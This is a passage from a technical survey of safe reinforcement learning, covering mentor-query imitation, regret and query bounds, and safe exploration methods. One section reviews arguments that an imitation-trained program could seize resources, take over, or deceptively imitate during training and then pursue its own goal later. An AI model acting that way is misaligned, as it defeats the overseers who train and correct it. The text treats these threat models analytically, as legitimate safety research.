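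$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 and $\delta$ at one in a million, this is on the order of a thousand queries. The first commenter agreed that the rule solved the query problem for this simple case, but thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the ratio. The commenter also asked whether waiting for an answer is always safe, since many such systems might stop and query at the same time.

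### What the imitator gains and gives up

The imitation theorem compares whole histories, so unlike the pessimistic agent's precedent theorem, it makes no exception for actions the mentor takes. It also applies to events too complicated for any program to recognise, and its bounds hold at finite times.

Realizability is still necessary, though only for the mentor's policy. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption is often unrealistic for a human mentor, because no computational model will match a human exactly. They also have no general method for estimating $w$, which the designers need to choose $\alpha$.

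The imitator has these guarantees but no prospect of doing better than the mentor. In the coin-flip example, where heads earns twice as much as tails, the pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. A successful imitator keeps tossing a fair coin, no matter how much more reward it could get by stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same objection to pure imitation, that there is no reason to expect it to exceed the abilities of the people it imitates.

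An imitator mainly gives up the chance to outperform its human mentor. It is plausible that the pessimistic agent would do so, but Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument for this. Still, for tasks that people do badly, the chance of outperforming them is the main reason to build an agent.

### Using imitation to restrain a reward-seeker

A compromise is to let an agent seek reward but penalise it for moving too far from an imitator's policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator's policy to the agent's. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this approach can fail if the imitator averages its models in the ordinary Bayesian way.

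Every model of the mentor has a variant that behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, then follows a policy that gets nearly maximal reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the variant takes 30 more bits to describe, its weight is about a billionth of the original's. After the event, the agent can follow that policy for the rest of its life with a total penalty of about 30 bits, even if no mentor would ever behave that way. More training data barely helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

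The imitator that queries would in theory avoid this problem. It gives an action zero probability if any of the models it keeps does, so the penalty for taking that action is infinite. But this imitator is also intractable, and no experiment has tested the combination.

### The argument that imitation is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced program trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. The argument has three premises: no human has ever gained total control over humanity, very few people who did would accept human extinction, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. A program that took control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitator, so anyone who predicts this outcome needs a rigorous argument for it.

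Cohen and Hutter reply to six such arguments, three of which involve a part of the program that pursues its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires something to direct the program's attention, and that this part could best improve its predictions by first seizing the world's resources. They answer that the part's choices have only ever affected things inside the computation. A model of those effects that ends when the computation does is simpler than one that includes the outside world, and it explains the past equally well.

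In 2023, Yudkowsky added that a program able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. For example, a routine can work out which emails would get a factory built without sending any of them.

The third argument adapts work by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) on deceptive alignment. A part of the program with its own goal might imitate well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue the goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part contributes nothing to the imitation except approving the output of whatever does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the part. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on the program's architecture.

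The other three arguments concern ways the program could misinterpret its data. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler explanation of some human actions than "achieve it as a human would". The reply is that the program's explanation has to fit all its data, and no human has ever taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task. In Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story, a program concludes that it is the superintelligence in a story and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan for one that would work.

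Paul Christiano's 2016 argument is closest to the forum discussion about treacherous models. He imagined a hypothesis in which intelligent beings elsewhere broadcast the data and insert a few harmful errors to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world from a range of possible worlds. They argue that a model that picks from the same range directly, without the beings, is simpler and should have more weight. If they are right, $\varepsilon/\delta$ is small and the imitator needs few extra queries, but they compare the models informally and don't calculate the ratio.

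The replies are stronger than the opening argument. No human has controlled humanity, but none has had the opportunity, so history is little evidence of what a person would do with the speed or number of copies a program might have. The argument then depends on the second premise, which concerns only extinction and would still allow many lesser disasters. The third premise is weakest in situations unlike those in the data, where an ordinary Bayesian imitator must give some probability to actions that no human would take. An imitator used alone would take such actions only rarely. Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to agents that seek reward over the long term. They want regulators to restrict those agents but not to place the same burden on imitators.

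## Bounding mistakes and questions in finite time

Mentee and the pessimistic agent are guaranteed to match their mentors only in the limit, so a vehicle could crash in its first week, or query its mentor every minute for ten years, without violating either guarantee. This is a serious weakness when an early error can be permanent, but acceptable when the agent can recover and loses only the time it spent learning. The precedent theorem covers every step but doesn't limit the number of queries, and the imitator's query bound is very loose.

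A bound for a finite horizon $T$ limits the total regret and the number of queries over the first $T$ steps. When regret is counted from the first step, bounding it also limits the probability of an unrecoverable mistake. Suppose $T$ is one million, the mentor earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent's expected regret is at most 30,000. An agent that crashes in the first half of the run and earns nothing afterward loses at least 500,000 in reward, so the probability of such a crash is at most 30,000/500,000, or 6%.

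### Finitely many states

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a bound of this kind for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The agent knows how much reward each state brings but not which actions lead where. It has a list of $N$ hypotheses, each combining a set of transition probabilities with a policy the mentor might be following. The true combination must be on the list.

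Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor, and requires the advisor to be "$\varepsilon$-sane". This means that in every state

- the mentor never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap, and
- the mentor takes an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent with a probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

The first requirement is stricter than it looks because it applies to every state, including those the mentor would never have reached alone. The second is mild, since a mentor can waste 99 steps out of 100 as long as this does no lasting harm.

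The agent works in blocks of steps. At the start of each block, it draws a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and adopts the policy that is optimal under it. It takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still holds, the mentor might take the same action in that state. Otherwise it queries the mentor, who acts instead. The agent also permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

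Suppose a vehicle comes to a frozen lake. In one of its hypotheses the mentor sometimes drives across, and in another the mentor never does. As long as it holds both, it will ask the mentor. Once it has discarded the second, it may drive onto the ice, even if it has never seen the mentor do so. If the true hypothesis is still on the list, every action that passes the check is one the real mentor might take, and by the first requirement such an action can't lead into a trap. The agent therefore learns which actions are safe without seeing a disaster.

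Each query also has to be informative. The agent asks only when hypotheses with a total probability of at least $\eta$ disagree with the others about what the mentor might do, and Kosoy shows that the answer then provides information on the order of $\eta\varepsilon$. At the start the agent lacks only $\ln N$ units of information, so the expected number of queries is on the order of

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

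A high threshold $\eta$ saves queries, but the agent may discard the true hypothesis and lose its protection. With $N$ hypotheses, the probability of this is at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 9% when $N = 10$ and $\eta = 1\%$. Kosoy balances the number of queries against this risk by lowering $\eta$ as the agent's horizon grows.

The resulting bound uses geometric discounting, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $T$. With regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the best possible policy as the reference,

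$$\text{regret} \;\le\; C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

for any $\gamma$ close enough to 1. Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ is roughly the most reward that a recoverable error can cost, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. In total reward, the regret grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$. The number of queries grows only as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, except in cases whose probability goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For a horizon of one million steps and with all the other factors set to 1, these are about 32,000 units of reward and 32 queries.

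The other factors are far from 1. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\bar t = 9$ and $C = 1$. The regret bound then falls below its trivial value of 1 only when the horizon exceeds about 280 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon has to exceed 550 trillion steps. A poor mentor affects the regret bound much less. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples the regret bound, although it multiplies the main term of the query bound by about 28.

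This result is unusually strong because of its reference policy: Mentee and the imitator only have to do as well as their mentors, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even if its mentor is mediocre. An agent that asked at every step would not achieve this. For example, a mentor who pulls arms at random in a bandit can be $\varepsilon$-sane, because no action is a trap, but an agent that always asked this mentor would never do better than random. However, the designers have to fix the horizon in advance, because the block length and the threshold depend on it.

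*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of help. The learner specifies a policy and requests *rollouts*, samples of what would happen if someone followed it. In a large class of environments with traps, the learner's "active regret" over $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and the number of rollout transitions it requests grows only as $\log T$. With constants set to 1, a million steps would give a regret of 1,000 and about 14 requested transitions. On some illustrative grids, the algorithm did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard exploration algorithms.

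These figures look much better than Kosoy's, but they leave out a factor that depends on the environment and roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), this factor makes both the regret and the number of rollouts grow linearly with $T$ in the worst case. Rollouts are also harder to supply than the help Kosoy's mentor gives, because the mentor only has to act. Someone providing rollouts has to find out where a policy leads without letting the learner try it, for instance with a good simulator.

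Both results assume finitely many states, so with a long enough horizon an agent could ask about every one of them. Plaut and colleagues (2025) add that both regret bounds grow linearly with the number of states. Kosoy's published bound depends instead on the number of hypotheses, and Kosoy leaves a bound in terms of states to future work. But a vehicle with a camera will almost never see the same image twice, so it can't ask about every state.

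### Multiplying the chances of survival

The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues allows infinitely many states but first simplifies the goal to avoiding catastrophe. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes its situation, and either takes an action or queries the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe at this step, provided that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of getting through all $T$ steps, and the regret compares this probability for the mentor and for the agent on the same inputs:

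$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes a payoff, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

Sublinear regret, the usual goal, would be too weak here. A risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per step goes to zero as $T$ grows, but at $T = 100$ the risk is 10% per step, and the agent has only about one chance in 38,000 of surviving all 100 steps. That chance shrinks further as $T$ increases. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for *subconstant* regret, which means that total regret, not just the average, goes to zero as $T$ grows. Total regret usually can't shrink during a run, so the guarantee compares different agents, each with parameters set for a given $T$. An agent built for a million steps has to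 be more careful at each step than one built for a thousand.

Low regret is also little assurance of safety if the mentor is dangerous. If the mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within $T$ steps, the agent may have the same chance. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

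### Local generalization

An agent that never sees the same input twice has to apply the mentor's answers to inputs the mentor wasn't asked about. The assumption that makes this possible is *local generalization*: what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, there is a constant $L$ such that for all inputs $x$ and $x'$

$$\left|\,\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\,\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

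If $L = 0.5$ and two inputs are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one input to the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most half a percentage point.

The inequality applies only to actions that the mentor takes nearby. Steering off a bridge can be fatal at every point without violating the inequality, because the mentor never steers off. This makes the assumption much easier to accept than one that rules out disasters close to a safe action.

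The assumption does constrain the mentor wherever the mentor switches from one action to another. The inputs on either side of the switch are almost identical, so both actions must be almost equally safe there. The assumption therefore suits mentors who leave a margin of safety, such as a driver who brakes 50 metres before a barrier and could safely have braked a moment later. A driver who always brakes at the last possible moment violates it.

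Local generalization also follows from a more familiar condition. If the payoff of each action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the mentor always takes the safest action, then it holds with the constant $2L$. When the agent at $x$ copies the mentor's action from $x'$, that action's payoff differs between the two points by at most $L$ times the distance. At $x'$, the copied action is at least as good as the action the mentor would take at $x$, whose payoff also differs between the two points by at most $L$ times the distance.

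Whether the assumption holds depends on how the $n$ numbers encode the situation. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that simply used the width would violate the assumption. They answer that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know the encoding or $L$, as long as it can measure how far a new state is from earlier ones. This is a fair answer to the mathematical question, but the practical difficulty then becomes designing a distance measure that is right at the points where danger rises suddenly.

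### Why similarity is necessary, and why it isn't enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, an agent that queries the mentor at a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. This holds for very simple mentors and random inputs too.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. The mentor takes action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else, and any other choice is fatal. Suppose the agent can make 1,000 queries in a million steps and there are about 31,600 sections. Its chance of ever asking in the secret section is at most 3.2%, but about 32 of the million random inputs will fall there. If the agent treats that section like the others and takes action 0, it causes a catastrophe. If it takes action 1 in a section it hasn't asked about, it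 has almost certainly picked the wrong section, which is also fatal.

Local generalization limits the harm a single wrong guess can do near an input the agent has asked about. But a second theorem shows that this isn't enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. This time a coin toss decides which of the two actions is safe in each section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and becomes more dangerous towards the middle, as fast as $L$ allows.

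With $L = 1$ and the same numbers as before, a wrong guess carries an average risk of about 8 in a million. But the agent has no information about at least 97% of the sections, so it guesses wrong at nearly half of its million steps. These risks add up to about 3.8, so the agent's chance of survival is about $e^{-3.8}$, or 2%, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The number of sections must lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. If there were a million, the risks would be so small that even an agent wrong every time would survive with probability at least $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%. For any agent whose queries grow more slowly than $T$, a suitable number of sections exists, and the agent's regret goes to 1. The result holds even if the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

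### Mentors simple enough to learn

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. They measure richness in two standard ways. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of errors that even the best learner makes in the worst case when it predicts the mentor's action at each step and then sees the right answer. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible combination of actions.

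The class of rules "brake if the distance is below some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing distances in the range where the learner is still unsure and cause an error every time. A finite VC dimension is therefore enough only if the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that they are partly random and no small region of inputs can become very likely.

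Under either condition, the agent's regret and the fraction of steps on which it makes a query both go to zero as $T$ grows. For an input of $n$ numbers, the regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

For inputs on a line, the same paper has a simpler algorithm with explicit constants, and it works for braking thresholds even against an adversary. It divides the line into intervals of length $1/g$, where the designers choose $g$. The agent asks once in each interval and then repeats the mentor's answer there. After $T/g$ steps in the same interval, it splits the interval in half and asks again. If the inputs span a range of length $D$ and the mentor's policy consists of $K$ stretches with one action each, then

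$$\text{queries} \le (D+4)\,g, \qquad R_T \le \frac{2LKT}{g^2}$$

For a braking threshold, $K$ is 2. With a million steps, $L = 1$, $D = 1$ and $g$ set to 10,000, the agent makes at most 50,000 queries, and its survival probability is at most 4 percentage points below the mentor's. With $g$ at 4,000, the limits are 20,000 queries and 25 percentage points. These are useful guarantees over a realistic period, which the earlier approaches could not offer. They cover a task with one measurement and a mentor who switches between actions only once.

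### From catastrophe to reward in three steps

An agent that only avoids catastrophe can be useless, like a car that stays parked to avoid crashing. The 2024 paper leaves open whether an agent can also earn high reward in an environment with traps, no resets and few queries. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues show that it can, under similar assumptions. Each state now depends on the previous state and action, and local generalization applies to the probabilities of the next state. The regret compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start in the same state and each follows its own path. The reward lost to a crash therefore counts in full, unlike in guarantees that start the comparison from the agent's own history.

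The proof starts from an ordinary learner and makes it safe in three *reductions*, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

**Learning from a sample of answers.** The ordinary learner predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees the right answer. The first reduction shows it the answer only at randomly chosen steps, $k$ out of $T$ on average, and it learns only from those. For each error the learner sees, it therefore makes about $T/k$ errors in total. If a class has a Littlestone dimension of 5, the ordinary learner makes at most 5 errors. With a million steps and about 31,600 random queries, the new learner makes at most 158 on average.

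**Asking in unfamiliar states.** Each of these errors could still be fatal. The second reduction adds a check before every action:

1. The learner from the first reduction, now the default, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its record of unfamiliar states in which it queried the mentor, and finds the nearest one where the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the proposed action.
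4. Otherwise it queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the state to its record.

A state can be familiar for one action and unfamiliar for another. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a vehicle's default is to keep its speed in a bend. If the mentor braked in a recorded state at a distance of 0.02, but the nearest recorded state in which the mentor kept the same speed is at a distance of 0.3, the vehicle asks the mentor.

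When the agent acts without asking, the mentor has already taken the same action in a state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, so by local generalization an error lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L\varepsilon$. With $L = 1$ and a single number describing the state, Plaut and colleagues' formula sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 for a million steps. The 158 errors then put the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe at most 0.158, or about 16 percentage points, below the mentor's. The number of additional queries depends mostly on how many regions of width $\varepsilon$ the agent has to ask about, which is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^n$ when $n$ numbers describe the state.

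**Splitting the regret.** The third reduction doesn't change the agent. It shows that an agent with this protection also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor. Let $M$ be the expected total reward on the mentor's own path, and $A$ the expected total that the agent earns. Let $B$ be the expected total if each step brought the reward that the mentor's action would earn in the agent's current state. The regret is then

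$$M - A = (M - B) + (B - A)$$

The first difference, $M - B$, is the *state-based regret*, which measures how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's. The second, $B - A$, is the *action-based regret*, which measures how much worse the agent acts in its situations than the mentor would. The cleaning robot, for example, can earn 0.8 per step upstairs and 0.1 downstairs. If it falls down the stairs and then cleans the lower floor exactly as the mentor would, its action-based regret stops growing, but its state-based regret grows by 0.7 at every step. If it instead wastes one step upstairs and ends up in no worse a situation, it has only action-based regret.

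Action-based regret is easy to bound, because the agent's actions differ from the mentor's at only a few steps. In the example, 158 errors lose at most 158 units of reward. State-based regret is harder to bound, because one bad action can affect all later steps. Suppose each error changes the probability of reaching any given set of next states by at most 0.001. If the mentor took over immediately afterwards, the error would change the probability of any later situation by at most 0.001. The changes from separate errors add up to at most 0.158, so being in worse states reduces reward by at most 0.158 per step, or about 158,000 over the million steps.

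This argument requires the agent to have low catastrophe regret for *every* payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues get this with little extra work, because their agent never sees payoffs or rewards and so behaves the same way whatever they are. But this also means the agent can't seek rewards. It gets nearly as much reward as its mentor by predicting what the mentor would do, which makes it closer to the imitator of the previous section than to Mentee. The proof doesn't show that it can improve on its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can.

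### The price of more dimensions

Apart from constants, logarithms and the richness of the policy class, the final theorem gives the same rate for the regret and for the number of queries:

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

Both therefore grow more slowly than $T$ for every $n$, but only barely when $n$ is large. With all other factors set to 1, the formula gives:

| Numbers describing a state ($n$) | Queries in a million steps | Steps until queries fall to 1% of the total |
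|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 316,000 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 534,000 | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 934,000 | $10^{404}$ |

The cause is that the number of separate regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A line of length 1 has 1,000 regions of width 0.001, but a ten-dimensional cube has $10^{30}$. To keep the agent from having to ask about them all, the formula raises the threshold $\varepsilon$ for a million steps from 0.001 in one dimension to about 0.28 in ten. The agent then treats states as familiar even when they are over a quarter of the cube's width apart. With $L = 1$ and a Littlestone dimension of 5, the bound on the extra probability of catastrophe is 2.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 10 percentage points only after about $2\times 10^{37}$ steps, compared with 6 million steps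 in one dimension.

In practice, the theorem supports an agent whose situation can be described by one or two measurements, such as a controller that adjusts a dose to a single blood value. With ten measurements, the mentor would still make more than half of the decisions in the first million steps, so the agent would save little work. A camera image consists of many thousands of numbers. Compressing it to two or three numbers would help a great deal, but the encoding would have to distinguish all the situations that call for different actions.

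Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound for infinitely many states has exactly the same exponent, even though it assumes that the agent can recover from every error. Irreversible mistakes therefore don't explain the poor rate. In terms of this exponent, a mentor who answers questions fully compensates for the agent's inability to recover from errors. However, the agent also takes up the mentor's time, which an agent in a recoverable environment doesn't need.

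### What stands in the way of using it

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, for several reasons besides the dimension problem. The first is the amount of computation it needs. When the VC dimension $d$ is finite, the agent compares a large sample of policies from the class, and the known upper bound on the sample's size is $(41\,T)^d$. With $d = 5$ and $T$ equal to a million steps, that could be as many as $10^{38}$ policies. Some methods avoid listing every policy, but nobody has yet adapted them to this agent.

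The agent also has to measure distances between states perfectly. This amounts to perfectly detecting unfamiliar situations, which is still a major open problem. A detection error is worse than an error by the default learner, because the check limits the damage if the default proposes the wrong action, but nothing does if the check classifies an unfamiliar state as familiar. Plaut and colleagues suggest that future work could use a more realistic model of detection or a less strict form of local generalization.

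The model also assumes that the agent observes the state completely and knows a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. Both assumptions are standard in this kind of theory but limiting, and the second is another form of realizability. The mentor in this model also always takes the same action in the same state, which a person who gets tired or changes their mind does not do.

Some of the limits look easier to remove. The agent starts with no data and learns only from queries, so a record of the mentor's earlier work could replace many of the questions and might improve the bounds considerably. Plaut and colleagues would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. Their example is a person who becomes more careful with food after serious food poisoning. The present model doesn't allow this kind of learning because the agent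 never observes how well its actions turned out.

The table lists the four results without constants. For Kosoy's result the horizon $T$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$.

| Result | State space | Condition on the mentor | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2019) | Finite, with finitely many hypotheses | Never enters a trap, and takes an optimal action with probability above $\varepsilon$ in every state | $T^{3/4}$, against the best policy | $T^{1/4}$ |
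| Maillard and colleagues (2019) | Finite | Supplies rollouts of any policy the learner specifies | $\sqrt{T}$ "active regret", but linear in the worst case | $\log T$ rollout transitions, but linear in the worst case |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Infinite, $n$ dimensions | Fixed policy from a known, learnable class, with local generalization | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, in added probability of catastrophe against the mentor | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\log T$ |
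| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Infinite, $n$ dimensions | Fixed policy from a known, learnable class, with local generalization of the next state's probabilities | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\log T$, in reward against the mentor | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

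## Exploring only where a way back or a safety limit is known

An agent can explore without a mentor if it starts with enough knowledge to avoid traps. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a novice learning to fly a model helicopter. She lifts it just off the ground, puts it down again, and for a while stays low enough that it would land safely if she switched it off.

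According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), *safe exploration* differs from other safe reinforcement learning in that every policy the agent uses while learning must be safe, not only the final one. Stopping the experiment just before a dangerous state isn't enough, because the agent may already be unable to avoid it. For example, no policy can prevent a crash when a car is one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 50 km/h.

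### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent has a home state $s_0$ and beliefs about the transition probabilities of its environment, a Markov decision process. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that would then bring the agent home with a probability of at least $\delta$:

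$$\mathbb{E}_P\,\mathbb{E}_P^{\pi_o}\!\left[\Pr\nolimits_P^{\pi_r}(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T)\right] \ge \delta$$

The outer average is over the transition probabilities $P$ that the agent considers possible. Among the $\delta$-safe policies, the agent chooses the one that maximizes reward plus an exploration bonus, an artificial reward for visiting unfamiliar places.

The return policy must be the same for every $P$. Suppose the agent knows that one of two paths out of a valley leads home and the other over a cliff, but not which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

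Averaging the possible environments into one would also be a mistake. If a gate is equally likely to be permanently locked or permanently open, the average is a gate that opens on half of all attempts. An agent planning with this average would conclude that it can always get through by trying again.

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that an agent can check efficiently. This condition uses the averaged transition probabilities but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain step. In their grid worlds, the penalty for a step that is possible with probability $p$ is $2p(1-p)$, about twice what is necessary. If the only way back has an 80% chance of being open, the agent estimates its risk of being stranded as 40% instead of 20%.

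In these grids, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. An explorer without the safety condition soon dropped into a place it couldn't leave. The safe explorer refused one drop until it had seen more of the map and found a way back. In randomly generated grids, the safety condition increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered, because an agent that gets stuck early explores very little.

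Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They measured how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety condition | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety condition got stuck in a crater. A safety level of 1, meaning a certain return, was impossible on this terrain. The rover that accepted plans with up to a 30% chance of not getting back learned the most.

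These percentages apply to each plan, not the whole expedition, because the agent plans again after every step and treats its current position as the new home. If it took the full 2% risk 34 times, it would have only about a 50% chance of never being stranded. Being able to return also doesn't prevent harm to anything else, since a robot could knock a person over, return home and still meet the condition.

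### Extending a safe region

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds a safety limit to the return condition. In the paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, each state $s$ has a safety value $r(s)$, and the agent must visit only states where this value is at least a threshold $h$. For a rover, the value could depend on how steep the ground is. The agent knows where each action leads, but it learns safety values only from noisy measurements.

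It starts in a *seed*, a set of states that it knows to be safe. A single state is enough if one of its actions leads back to it. The agent can go beyond the seed because the safety value is smooth: it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for the safety value of each state. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of smooth functions, supplies these limits from the measurements so far.
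2. It classifies a state as safe if some state $s'$ in its current region has a lower limit of at least $h$ plus $L$ times the distance between the two.
3. It adds a state to the region only if it can reach the state from the region in one step and return through safe states.
4. It looks for *expanders*, states in the region where a favourable measurement would prove another state safe.
5. It takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the most uncertain value and measures there.

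For example, suppose the threshold is 0 and $L$ is 0.1 per metre. If the agent is confident that its square has a value of at least 0.35, it can classify everything within 3.5 metres as safe. If $L$ were 1 per metre, the same measurement would cover only 35 centimetres. The agent will hardly move if designers set $L$ too high, and it may walk off a cliff if they set it too low.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers choose, the agent never visits a state below the threshold and after finitely many measurements has a region $\hat S$ that satisfies

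$$\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat S \subseteq \bar R_0(S_0)$$

$S_0$ is the seed, and $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is the largest region an agent could reach by repeated expansion if it knew each safety value inside the region to within $\varepsilon$. With perfect measurements, the region would be $\bar R_0(S_0)$. So the agent finds everything that any algorithm with the same starting knowledge and accuracy could prove safe without taking a risk.

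An agent is optimal within the safely reachable region if it does as well as the best policy that never leaves that region. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that a newer algorithm, which needs less computation, comes close to this standard. The result still requires a smooth safety value, and the standard excludes any reward outside the region, however large.

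Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover, using real terrain data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover couldn't leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without taking an unsafe action. A version that ignored the return condition got stuck, and one that ignored the safety limit drove across the crater's edge. A version without expanders was safe but covered much less ground.

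Turchetta and colleagues placed the rover's safety limits about 1.4 standard deviations from the estimate, which is far less cautious than the theorem requires. At a 5% failure probability, the theorem's formula would put them at least 480 standard deviations away by the last iteration, and the rover would hardly have left its starting area. The experiment shows that the return condition and the safety limit are both useful, but not that the guarantee is practical.

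### A limit on expected cost

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must keep the cost within a limit. In the simplest case, which Plaut and colleagues include in their survey of assumptions, the agent knows from the start which actions are catastrophic. It can explore the others freely, but the designers must already have found every danger.

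*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes less. The agent doesn't know the costs, rewards or transition probabilities, but it has a policy whose expected cost per episode, $c^0$, is below the limit $\tau$. The environment resets after each episode.

At first the agent just follows this safe policy. Once it has enough data to be confident that the policy's cost is well below the limit, it considers others. It estimates their rewards optimistically and their costs pessimistically, and takes the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. With high probability, no policy it uses ever exceeds the limit. Its regret, compared with the best policy within the limit, grows over $K$ episodes roughly as

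$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\tau - c^0}$$

if the other factors stay fixed. The difference $\tau - c^0$ is the slack that the agent can use for exploration.

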